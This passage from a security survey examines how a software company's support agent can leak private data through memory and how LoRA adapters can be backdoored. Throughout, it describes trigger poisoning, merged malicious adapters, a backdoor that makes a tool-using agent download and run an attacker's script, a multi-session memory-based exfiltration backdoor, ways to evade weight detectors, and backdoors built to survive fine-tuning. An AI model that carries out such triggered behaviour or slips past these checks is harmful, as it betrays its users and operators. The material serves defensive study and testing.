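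A filter that labels one note at a time can't catch every leak. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a set of 288 synthetic cases in which a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining several sessions. For example, one note may say that a client will cancel 40 accounts in June, and another that its Leeds office has 40 accounts. An email that combines the two reveals that the office may be closing. Tests on six memory systems showed that what the details reveal depends mostly on how they connect, so checking which details reach the agent isn't enough.

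Memory can also lead people to disclose more over time. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin studied this with simulated users in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026). When an agent mentions a remembered detail, it invites the user to confirm or add to it, then saves the reply. By the later sessions, all the models leaked more with memory than without it. In a pilot with eight people, the agent's memory also led to more inferences about every participant. Filtering reduced the leakage but made the answers worse.

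HEAMS, a 2026 benchmark that Lin and colleagues cite, found a similar tradeoff. A policy limiting what the agent recalled reduced leaks, but the agent also left out more information it was allowed to share. A company that judges agents only by how much they leak would therefore favor one that shares almost nothing.

Organising the memory by subject may have smaller drawbacks. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* divided memories into fixed groups without changing their content. This reduced leaks between subjects in six of seven models, and groups adapted to the memories reduced them in all seven. The model still sees the groups, though, so it can still choose the wrong one.

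### MemPrivacy and EP-Mem

*MemPrivacy* (2026) hides sensitive values from a memory service in the cloud. A small model (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on the user's device finds them and replaces each with a placeholder that shows its type, such as "email address 1". The cloud stores and searches the text with placeholders, and the device keeps the list that matches each placeholder to its real value. Because the types remain, the agent can still tell an email address from a diagnosis. In the paper's tests, this preserved more of the memory's usefulness than ordinary masking. The benchmark covers 200 users and more than 155,000 sensitive items.

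This limits what someone can learn by breaking into the cloud service, including by inverting its embeddings. But any value the small model misses goes to the cloud in plain text. The method also doesn't solve the problem with the hospital email if the device restores the real details before the customer sends it.

*EP-Mem* (2026) addresses that problem with a policy file in which the user defines their relationship with each recipient and what that person may learn. The agent applies the policy when it stores memories, retrieves them and writes messages, so a doctor and a colleague can get different answers from the same records. *EP-Mem* argues that users need detailed rules for only a few close relationships.

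That may be realistic for a personal assistant, but few customers would write such a file for a software company's support agent. The company could instead set one default that limits messages to anyone other than the customer to the product, its version and the status of the ticket. It should build these messages from fixed fields, because a model that writes freely can still mention the hospital.

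## Checking a LoRA adapter before loading it

Staff can't check an adapter by reading it, as they could a note or a manual page. If the support company downloads its adapter from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, it has to judge the file by its source and by how the model behaves with it loaded. Statistics computed from the weights can sometimes help.

### Why ordinary tests pass

A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Tests without the trigger measure only how well the adapter does its advertised job, and an attacker wants it to do that job well.

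Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model. The adapter labels prompts as injections or as benign, so a company might download one like it as a security filter. Lelle started with 546 ordinary training examples, then added copies of some of the injections, each labeled "benign" and preceded by a citation of an internet standard (an RFC).

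With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, the adapter let through all 60 test injections that began with the trigger. It still labelled 95.7% of the ordinary test prompts correctly, the same share as an adapter trained on clean data. The table shows the share of triggered injections that got through for this model and a larger one from the same family. Unless noted otherwise, figures are averages of three training runs.

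| Poisoned examples added | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

On the smaller model, most of the rise in the attack's success rate happens between 15 and 25 examples. The 100% result comes from a single run, but averages of 92% at 23 examples and 94% at 24 make it believable. Results in this range also vary between runs. At 22 examples, the average was 69% with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and Lelle attributes the variation mainly to which injections the training script happened to copy. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, so a company can't assume that a bigger model is safer. Using a smaller adapter, with rank 8 instead of 16, weakened the attack to a 53% success rate at 25 examples, with no loss of ordinary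 accuracy.

An attacker can even make a malicious adapter better than clean ones. *The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 NDSS paper by Dong, Xue and colleagues, describes two ways of doing this. In one, a stronger model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the attacker's content fits naturally into fluent answers. In the other, the attacker trains a heavily poisoned adapter and adds it to a popular harmless one. A backdoored medical adapter, trained on data that was 1% poisoned, recommended the attacker's drug in more than 92.5% of triggered cases. GPT-4 and human raters judged the malicious adapters' ordinary answers to be about as good as those of clean ones, or better.

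### The publisher and the file

Download counts and leaderboard positions are poor evidence of safety. The company should first find out who published the adapter and whether the publisher has a reputation to lose. It should reach the download page through the publisher's own website, because anyone can open an account with a similar name. Chen, Sun and colleagues point out in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) that individual developers usually publish adapters and that nobody formally certifies them.

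Next, the company needs to know that it has the file the publisher released. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. If the publisher lists the hash on the same page as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature is a stronger check than a hash alone. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and the company checks the signature with a public key it got through a different route. The company should also request one fixed version of the adapter, since a publisher can usually upload new files under the same name.

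Even a correctly signed adapter may come from a dishonest publisher, or from an honest one who trained on poisoned data without knowing it.

Some adapter files can run code as they load, before anyone has tested the model. Older PyTorch files can do this because they use Python's pickle format. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout. The company should accept only safetensors and refuse any adapter that requires the publisher's own Python code. These rules stop an attack on the server during loading but don't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

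These checks can't stop at the download. An intruder who can write to the company's model server can replace an approved adapter, which is tampering. Chen and colleagues show how closely the replacement can resemble the original. Their attack needs only the public adapter and its documentation:

1. A language model writes inputs for the adapter's task, and the original adapter supplies the answers.
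2. The attacker keeps inputs that activate parts of the adapter that earlier inputs did not, until new inputs stop adding coverage.
3. The attacker uses these examples to train a heavily poisoned adapter.
4. A merging program combines it with the original, keeping the original's numbers where they matter most for normal work.

Chen and colleagues tried this on six public adapters, including one for medical questions and one for database queries. On four of them, the backdoor activated by accident 50–70% less often than with earlier methods. The replacement has the same structure as the original, so its file size will match if it also stores its numbers in the same format. Its score on the company's tests may also match, but its hash will be different.

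The server should therefore check the adapter's hash against a list it can't edit every time it loads the adapter. The list has to cover the small configuration file as well as the weights. In Dong and colleagues' notation, the model multiplies the product of the adapter's matrices by $\alpha/r$ before adding it, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a setting in the configuration file. With their values of $\alpha=16$ and $r=8$, the factor is 2. An intruder who changes $\alpha$ from 16 to 160 makes the adapter ten times as strong without changing its weights.

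### Testing behaviour with unusual inputs

The company doesn't know the trigger, but it can put many different phrases in front of its test prompts and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Lelle built a detector from this idea. Let $r_p$ be the share of test injections that the adapter labels benign when phrase $p$ comes first. For $m$ phrases, the detector computes

$$\text{mean}=\frac1m\sum_p r_p,\qquad \text{gap}=\max_p r_p-\text{mean}.$$

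Suppose 20 phrases have no effect and a 21st lets through half of the injections. The mean rate is only 2.4%, but the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 47.6 percentage points. If a backdoor reacts to nearly every phrase, that gap is close to zero, so the mean is more useful.

With 21 phrases and 60 injections, each adapter needs 1,260 short model runs. Lelle tested 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 poisoned. When some of the phrases cited RFCs, both statistics separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones, even if the phrases did not include the exact trigger. Without any RFC citations, the gap detected 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the mean detected 26. The missed adapters all had weak backdoors, made with 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

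This result depends on what the adapter learned to react to. The Qwen adapter's backdoor was tied to the token "RFC". With 50 poisoned examples, 96% of injections got through with citations of other RFCs, but only 17% did with citations of other standards in the same form. A tester who tried a range of official-looking citations but no RFCs would have seen little sign of the backdoor.

The token that activates the backdoor can also differ between models. When Lelle used the same training data on Llama 3.2 1B, the token was "per", the first word of the trigger. On the two adapters with strong backdoors, 84–90% of injections got through with phrases starting with "per", compared with 6–10% with other phrases. Even a meaningless phrase that began with "perfunctory" worked. Lelle can't yet explain why the two models picked up different tokens, so a tester can't predict which token to try.

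A second trigger on Qwen, a made-up claim of administrator approval, was harder to find. The backdoor reacted only to that sentence and close variants of it. When the probe phrases included none of these, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean adapter. The mean flagged two of the three poisoned adapters.

Lelle's threshold for the gap, 2.5 points, also leaves little room for error. With 60 test injections, two mistakes on a single phrase are enough to exceed it. In the second-trigger experiment, a clean adapter scored 3.1 points with the full set of phrases, which would have been a false alarm. The threshold did transfer to other models. It flagged all six poisoned adapters on Qwen 7B and all three on Llama, and passed the one clean adapter on each. These results are good evidence that the method catches strong backdoors whose trigger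 resembles one of the probes, but much weaker evidence of how often a company would reject a good adapter.

Searching for a trigger automatically may reduce guesswork. Lelle tried a simple version that starts with random phrases and keeps changing the ones that shift the model's answer most. It separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones, but he hasn't yet run it on the weaker backdoors that were hard to detect with the fixed phrases.

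The support agent does more than choose between two labels, so the company has to define what counts as bad behaviour. It could put each probe phrase in front of a few hundred sample tickets and count the agent's unjustified refund requests, emails to new addresses and links to unknown websites. The probes should include ordinary customer requests as well as strange phrases, since an attacker may choose a trigger that customers will type by chance.

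The company should also compare the model's refusals with and without the adapter. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that even training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour. An honest publisher can therefore release an adapter that makes a model refuse too few harmful requests. This problem appears without a trigger, so ordinary safety tests can reveal it.

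### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A detector that reads only the weights doesn't need to guess the trigger or run the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, designed one for screening the many adapters on a sharing site. It examines the adapter's update $BA$ to each of the four attention matrices in one layer. (Attention matrices control how the model relates tokens to each other.)

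Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a singular value $\sigma$ that measures how strongly the matrix acts along it. The idea is that a simple rule, such as outputting a certain word when the trigger appears, may put most of the update into one direction. A concentration statistic measures this:

$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_r},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest value. For an update with singular values (4, 3, 2, 1), $E=4/10=0.4$. For one with (9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), $E=9/10=0.9$. The totals are equal, but the second update acts almost entirely in one direction.

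The detector also records the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, the entropy of the singular values and the kurtosis of the matrix entries. Entropy is high when the singular values are close to equal (1.28 for the first example and 0.43 for the second). Kurtosis is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers, five statistics for each of four matrices, into a score.

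Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per detector. Each detector then correctly classified all 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters from its family. But a detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, so the test doesn't show how the detectors handle an unfamiliar attack.

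Lelle's simpler weight detector computes the size of the update to each of the 196 matrices the adapter changes, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of the results. On Qwen 1.5B, this separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones. On Qwen 7B, its AUC (the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores above a random clean one) fell from 1.000 to 0.645; guessing would give 0.5. The random numbers at the start of training affected the standard deviation more than the poisoning did.

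On Llama 1B, this statistic also failed (0.556), but four others separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. This is weak evidence because Lelle had 19 candidate statistics, and a useless one would perfectly separate two groups of three, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold he set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

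| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | 20 statistics from four attention matrices in one layer | Variation in update size across 196 matrices |
| Adapters used to calibrate it | 400 clean and 100 poisoned per model family | 4 clean, from one model at one rank |
| Best result | No errors on 100 new adapters in each of three families | No errors on the 34 adapters from Qwen 1.5B, 4 of which set the threshold |
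| Main weakness | Assumes that the attacker ignores the detector | AUC of 0.645 on Qwen 7B |

The two studies also differ on which signals reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was among the stronger single signals and overall size was the weakest. Lelle found nearly the opposite on Qwen 1.5B, where size identified backdoors almost perfectly and measures of concentration were close to guessing. The training tasks, attacks and adapted layers all differed, so each detector may have learned patterns specific to its own experiment.

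Another reason for caution is that the detectors read attention matrices, while an attack may depend more on feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. In one poisoned adapter, Lelle replaced the outputs of certain feed-forward matrices with those from a clean adapter, and the attack's success rate dropped from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with one kind of attention matrix never brought it below 47%. If an attacker trained only the feed-forward matrices, a detector that reads only attention matrices would have nothing to measure.

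Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume a non-adaptive attacker, one who doesn't try to avoid their detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to spread the update out. For example, they could replace the three small singular values in the second set above with 6, 4 and 3.5, in directions that ordinary prompts hardly use. The concentration would drop from 0.9 to 9/22.5 = 0.4, the same as in the harmless example, while the backdoor kept its full strength. The overall size of the update would rise, so the attacker would have to disguise that as well. Nobody has shown how hard it is to evade all 20 statistics together.

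Weight detectors make little sense for the support company, because a company that can train 400 clean adapters to calibrate a detector can also train the single adapter it needs. They make more sense for a sharing site, which can use the same detector to screen thousands of uploads and send the suspicious ones for behavioural tests.

### Adapters in combination

An adapter that passes every test alone may behave differently next to another. Loading two adapters on the same weight matrix gives

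$$W'=W+B_1A_1+B_2A_2.$$

Suppose the model refuses a request because its score for refusing is 0.5 higher than its score for complying. If each adapter lowers that margin by 0.3, the model still refuses with either one loaded, by 0.2. With both loaded, the margin is −0.1 and the model complies. (Real models don't add up this neatly, because each layer's output passes through further non-linear steps.)

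This can happen by accident, but an attacker could also arrange it by publishing two adapters. The first would contain a backdoor and an update that interferes with it, and the second would cancel the interference. Each adapter would look harmless on its own.

Merging can also hide a backdoor inside a single file. LoRATK, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, showed that an attacker can train one backdoor adapter and then merge it with many useful ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite it as evidence that backdoors spread as people reuse each other's adapters. The second attack by Dong and colleagues similarly combines a heavily poisoned adapter with a clean one. On its own, the poisoned adapter tends to produce the attacker's content even without the trigger, which a tester would notice. Adding the clean adapter suppresses this on ordinary prompts but leaves the triggered behaviour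 in place.

The company therefore has to test and approve the exact combination of adapters it will run, with the same scaling settings, rather than approve each adapter separately. Ten approved adapters can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the server should refuse to load any combination that staff haven't tested. The support agent uses only one adapter, so it won't have this problem unless someone adds another.

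### Loading the adapter into an agent with tools

Dong and colleagues also tested what a backdoored adapter can do when the model has tools. They loaded their adapters into LLaMA-33B, an older open-weight model, and connected it to a command line through the agent framework LangChain. The trigger was an ordinary request to download and install a popular code editor. The agent was meant to respond by downloading a script from the attacker's address and running it. The researchers used a harmless script in place of malware.

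A real user wouldn't type the trigger word for word, so the test used 100 rewordings of the request, written by GPT-3.5. The most effective adapter produced the attacker's download command for 99% of them, and 86% of the outputs would have run. It never produced the command for 100 unrelated requests. Its training data contained as many poisoned examples as clean ones, which is no obstacle for an attacker who controls the training. Training it required only one consumer graphics card.

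The attacks were less successful at making the agent send a phishing email. Standard poisoning put the attacker's link into 45–63% of the triggered emails at two poisoning levels, and the method that worked best on the command line was ineffective.

Dong and colleagues tried three defences against their attacks: analysing the weights, scanning for prompts that set off the backdoor, and training the model further. None protected fully. Some backdoors survive later training, so a company can't rely on its own training to remove one. On Hugging Face's advice, they also searched the reports on a vulnerability platform and found none of trojaned adapters. Researchers have shown that the attack works, but there was no sign by then that criminals were using it.

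The tests can miss a backdoor, so the agent's permissions have to limit what a backdoored adapter could do. The support agent doesn't need a command line, so it shouldn't have one. Staff can first run a new adapter on copies of old tickets, with a refund tool that only records requests and an email tool that sends nothing. The adapter could then handle a small share of real tickets, with the previous one ready to reload if something goes wrong.

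Some defences against prompt injection offer less protection against a backdoored adapter. If the model that writes CaMeL's plan or Progent's permissions has the adapter loaded, a trigger in the user's request can corrupt that plan or those permissions. Fixed rules in the tools, such as paying refunds only to the original card, still apply. If the company uses models to plan or check actions, it should run them without the downloaded adapter.

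### A backdoor that keeps its progress in memory

A backdoor can also spread an attack over several sessions by using the agent's long-term memory. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, built one for an agent that never has file access and network access in the same session. The attacker supplies the trigger once and then does nothing more:

1. The trigger appears in a user's request, and the agent writes a marker to memory.
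2. In a later session with file access, the agent reads the marker, copies the target data into memory and updates the marker.
3. In a session with network access, it sends the data to the attacker.

In sessions without the right tools, the agent does its normal work and leaves the marker alone. The attack is a Mealy machine, a set of rules in which the current state $s$ and the current conditions $\sigma$ determine the next state and the action:

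$$(s,\sigma)\mapsto(\delta(s,\sigma),\lambda(s,\sigma)).$$

Here $\delta$ gives the next state to save and $\lambda$ gives the action. Dai and colleagues trained each rule with separate single-session examples, so the model never saw the whole attack during training, and the memory connects the parts of the attack.

The agent completed every step correctly in 71.7–94.7% of the five-session tests on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a controlled configuration of OpenClaw, it did so in 85% of tests on each of two models. Without the trigger, the agents attempted the final step in at most 0.7% of tests on average. The researchers put the trigger directly into the first request, so these rates don't account for the difficulty of getting it there.

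Dai and colleagues assume that the victim downloads a complete model. But they trained the backdoored model with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a compressed base model, so an attacker could presumably distribute the same backdoor as an adapter.

Giving an agent file access and network access only in separate sessions delays this theft but doesn't stop it, although it would normally prevent the agent from sending files out. A test that clears the memory after each session would miss the last two steps. Another version of the attack acts only after the agent has seen three business conditions, in any order. Testers therefore need to keep the memory between sessions, change which tools are available, and read everything the agent writes.

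The marker is the easiest part to catch because it has to be in memory. The support agent's customer form has no field for an unexplained code or stolen text, but a model with a suitable backdoor could still record its progress by changing a customer's settings. Three operating systems and two contact methods make six combinations, which is enough for the basic attack's four states. The model would still have nowhere to put the stolen data. The confirmation button would show the customer each change to a preference, but it would also have to cover the operating system, which a customer might not think of as a preference.

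## Training and serving adapters on private or user data

The support company can avoid adapters from outside publishers by training its own on manuals, past tickets and the agent's session logs. But the tickets contain private details that the adapter may reveal, and customers wrote much of the text, so a dishonest customer can try to influence the training.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

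Membership inference works on adapters as well as on retrieval stores. An attacker who has a copy of a ticket can test whether the company trained the adapter on it.

The usual clue is the model's loss on the text, which is high when the model gives the actual words low probabilities. Training lowers the loss on the training examples. However, a dull, predictable ticket has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, correct for this with the public base model, which anyone who runs the adapter needs anyway. The simplest version of their score is the drop in loss:

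$$\text{drop}(x)=L_{\text{base}}(x)-L_{\text{base+adapter}}(x).$$

Suppose a routine password ticket has a loss of 1.3 on the base model and 1.2 with the adapter, while a ticket full of odd product codes has losses of 2.9 and 2.0. The adapter lowers the loss by 0.9 on the product-code ticket but only 0.1 on the password ticket, which suggests that the product-code ticket is more likely to be a training example. Comparing only the losses with the adapter would suggest the password ticket instead, because its loss is lower.

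LoRA-Leak combines ten existing attacks with five that Ran and colleagues improved by adding the base model as a reference. They trained adapters for three open models on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. They then tested whether the attacks, with full access to the adapter and the base model, could distinguish 512 training records from 512 others.

The strongest results were on Llama-2 7B, with AUCs of 0.765 for news, 0.721 for conversations and 0.775 for medical questions. Guessing would give 0.5. The best attack uses the least probable tokens in a text. On the medical questions, adding the base model raised its AUC from 0.689 to 0.775, while an attack based simply on the drop in loss reached 0.609.

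These adapters had trained for three passes through the data. After ten passes, the best AUC came close to 1.0 in some cases, so the company should stop training once the loss on held-out tickets stops falling. An earlier study found LoRA training data safe from membership inference, but Ran and colleagues point out that the study tested only one attack.

They also tested four defences on Llama-2. Only two reduced the risk while largely keeping the model useful, and neither brought the attacks down to the level of guessing. The first is dropout, which switches off a random share of the trainable units at each training step. Switching off 95% lowered the best attack AUC by up to 0.154. The second is to leave the "up" and "gate" feed-forward matrices out of the adapter. This lowered the best AUC to 0.620 for news, 0.628 for conversations and 0.654 for medical questions, though the medical model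 got moderately worse. Dropout is easier to try first because it adds almost no computation.

Of the other two defences, weight decay, which penalises large weights, made no difference. Differential privacy stopped the attacks almost completely, but training took 7 to 31 times as long and the models performed noticeably worse.

### Differentially private LoRA training

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the adapter. For each record $i$ in a batch of $B$, the program computes a gradient $g_i$, the change to the adapter's numbers that would best fit that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds random noise to the total, and updates the adapter with the result:

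$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

With $C=1$, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 doesn't change. The noise level $\sigma$ then determines how well the sum hides a single record.

The guarantee compares two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. For a training procedure $\mathcal M$ and any set $O$ of possible adapters,

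$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. At a budget of 8, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 2,981, and the guarantee is too weak to rule out an attack that recognises more than 99.9% of training records with a 1% false-alarm rate. The case for using the method at that budget therefore depends on how well real attacks perform against it.

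Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Leaky Students* for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student writes its own answer to a question. The teacher, which is also given a private reference answer, supplies the next-token probabilities that the student is trained to match. In the support company's case, the reference could be an employee's solution to a ticket. The student never trains on the private text itself.

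The attack still finds traces of it. The attacker trains eight comparison models on similar data without the suspected record, then has the student write answers to the suspected question. If the student gives a token a higher probability than all eight comparison models do, that counts as evidence that the record was in the training set. Across fifteen fully fine-tuned students, the mean AUC was 0.875. Comparing with only the base model, as LoRA-Leak does, gave 0.520, so an audit that used this method could have wrongly cleared these students.

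For one student, Qwen3-1.7B, Lu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA and with differentially private LoRA at a nominal budget of 8:

| Task | Training | AUC of the attack | Records recognised at 1% false alarms | Gain over the base model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Full | 0.92 | 41.8% | 5.00 |
| Mathematics | LoRA | 0.65 | 9.8% | 2.50 |
| Mathematics | Private LoRA | 0.49 | 1.4% | 1.67 |
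| Medical questions | Full | 0.97 | 74.0% | 3.98 |
| Medical questions | LoRA | 0.79 | 26.8% | 2.46 |
| Medical questions | Private LoRA | 0.50 | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| Code | Full | 0.85 | 43.4% | 0.57 |
| Code | LoRA | 0.66 | 14.6% | 0.14 |
| Code | Private LoRA | 0.51 | 2.7% | 0.07 |

Private training made the attack no better than guessing, but on medical questions it also removed almost all the benefit of training. The apparently better result in mathematics, a gain of 1.67 points, is four more correct answers out of 240, since the test has 30 problems with eight attempts each. Ordinary LoRA leaked less than full fine-tuning, perhaps partly because it learned less, but it still leaves a real risk. At the medical rate of 26.8%, a positive result would raise an attacker's confidence in a suspicion from 50% to 96%.

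The main attack needs the probability of each token. A weaker version needs only text, but the attacker must supply the beginning of the model's answer and see which token comes next. This version reached AUCs of 0.66–0.85 on the fully fine-tuned students. A chat page that hides token probabilities and keeps the conversation history on the company's server offers neither kind of access, so the attacker is more likely to be someone who has stolen the adapter file.

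Lu and colleagues applied the limit to each record, but a customer may have many records. If one customer wrote 40 tickets, the privacy budget for that customer can be up to 40 times the budget for a single ticket. The company should therefore compute and clip one combined gradient per customer.

### Recovering text from an adapter

An attacker who doesn't already have the training text has to extract it from the adapter's weights. *W2T* (2026) showed that the weights alone reveal attributes of the training data, which gives an attacker categories but not the sentences themselves. It tested this on adapters for CelebA and CUB, two collections of labelled images.

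Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to recover whole documents from adapters. They used skill documents, which tell an agent how to do a kind of task. Some developers now turn these documents into adapters to save space in the context window. The researchers load such an adapter on its base model and train a second small adapter on top, solely to make the model write out the document. They train this second adapter on some skills and test it on skills left out of training.

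The method recovered 39–44% of the key instructions when training had stored the document's text in the adapter. It recovered 1.3–1.5% with another skill's adapter loaded, so the information came from the original adapter. The best method that read the weights without running them recovered 22%. When the adapter had learned only from answers shaped by the document, the trained writers recovered 1–2% of the instructions.

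For adapters of that second kind, Swadha and colleagues had an agent run the model with and without the adapter and write instructions based on the differences. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, these instructions restored 58–71% of the adapter's benefit. But when the behaviour was easy to guess, an agent that improved its instructions by trial and error did as well without access to the adapter. Someone who stole an adapter could use such a method to reconstruct an unusual internal procedure, even if the company had never trained the adapter on the procedure's text.

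These experiments recovered instructions rather than private records, so they don't show how much of a customer's ticket an attacker could rebuild. They suggest that the company should train the model on example answers instead of making it reproduce confidential documents. Training on example answers isn't enough to hide whether a record was used, because the student models that Lu and colleagues attacked had not trained on the private text either.

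### From a customer's note to the weights

A false claim in a customer's notes can reach the weights if the company trains on highly rated sessions, as in the earlier example. A script that picks the training examples could select a session containing the false claim that annual plans come with a 60-day refund period.

The adapter's training depends on whether the script keeps the recalled note in each example. If it does, the model may mostly learn to follow notes. If the script removes notes to save space, the model learns to state the 60-day period without one. Once the company loads the adapter, the model can give the false answer to any customer. The billing check still prevents wrongful payments, but it doesn't stop the model from giving wrong answers.

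A single session probably wouldn't do much, since Lelle needed about 25 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor on the smaller Qwen model. If the company used at most two sessions per customer, an attacker would need 13 accounts to place that many. (The number needed in a much larger training set may be different.)

Pulipaka and colleagues showed the first half of this path on real products by planting false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. The evidence for the second half comes from laboratory experiments. Li and colleagues report that studies of fine-tuning attacks most often assume an attacker who can insert training examples, and in the experiments described here the researchers inserted the examples themselves. None of these experiments traced a customer's note through a deployed agent into its next adapter.

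The company can still block the path with little effort. Each training example should carry the source labels of everything in its context window, and the script should drop examples that rely on a stranger's page or an unconfirmed note. It should also drop any session about refunds or account changes. It shouldn't select examples by customer ratings alone, because the attacker supplies them. The main drawback is that the adapter learns less from difficult tickets, which are the most likely to involve outside pages. Staff also need to test the finished adapter, because Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks made at another.

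### Backdoors that survive later training

Training on clean data may not remove a backdoor that is already in the base model. A company's own training often erases simple backdoors, but *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, which is designed to survive continued fine-tuning.

The attacker acts only before releasing the model and picks an ordinary task that users will want to keep working. Let $g_c$ be the gradient for that task and $g_b(\tau)$ the gradient for the backdoor with trigger $\tau$. An automated search looks for the trigger that makes the two point in the most similar direction:

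$$\tau^*=\arg\max_\tau\frac{g_b(\tau)\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b(\tau)\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}.$$

The attacker then trains the model on both the task and the backdoor. When a user later trains on the clean task, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by roughly $-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$, where $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor and clean-task losses. If the gradients are similar, the backdoor's loss falls, so the user's own training strengthens the backdoor.

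This explanation is only approximate. In one comparison, the similarity was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for an ordinary trigger. Since 0.20 is also positive, the ordinary backdoor should have become slightly stronger, but its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Cui and colleagues measure the gradients at the model's last layer rather than across all its weights, which may explain the mismatch.

They planted backdoors that made three small models refuse to answer when the trigger appeared in a film review. They then trained the models on clean reviews, and after that on code and mathematics. The table shows how often the trigger worked:

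| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ordinary | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Ordinary | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results in the last column depend on a common training practice called replay. While training the model on code and mathematics, the researchers mixed in some of the clean reviews so that it wouldn't forget the earlier task. Without replay, P-Trojan's success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the model also preserved the old skill and the backdoor.

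Cui and colleagues didn't test LoRA. Because LoRA freezes all the original weights, a backdoor in the base model stays there, and the adapter can at most counteract it. The backdoor could therefore plausibly survive LoRA training, but researchers still need to test this, and to test models larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found a similar pattern in an image classifier. Three ordinary backdoors stopped working after the model learned two or three new tasks. They then designed attacks that place the backdoor in parts of the network that later training hardly changes. In one measurement, the weights of neurons in these parts changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons.

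The company therefore shouldn't count on next month's training to remove a backdoor from this month's adapter. Training each adapter from the original base model is safer than continuing from the previous adapter, because a backdoor in the old adapter's weights can't carry over. This takes more computing time, and a poisoned example left in the training set will still poison the new adapter.

### Serving many adapters on one base model

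If the support company has large business clients, it might train a separate adapter on each client's tickets. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes providers that run thousands of adapters on a shared base model and load each one as requests come in. This saves memory, but the server must pick the right adapter for every request.

A routing mistake would send one client's question to an adapter trained on another client's tickets. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) presents a service that runs one fixed adapter inside a hardware-protected virtual machine. It leaves isolation between several adapters to future work, and proposes that authorisation should then cover which adapter a request uses and what that adapter's owner allows. Published measurements of leaks between adapters are hard to find, so the size of this risk is unknown. The basic control, as with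 customer notes, is for the server to choose the adapter from the client's login, never from a name in the request. If it can't find the right adapter, it should use the base model alone, even if the answer is worse.

Prompt caches need a similar check. An adapter changes the values the model computes from a text, so values saved under one customer's adapter are wrong for another's. The cache key should therefore include the exact adapter version along with the customer's salt, which protects against timing attacks.

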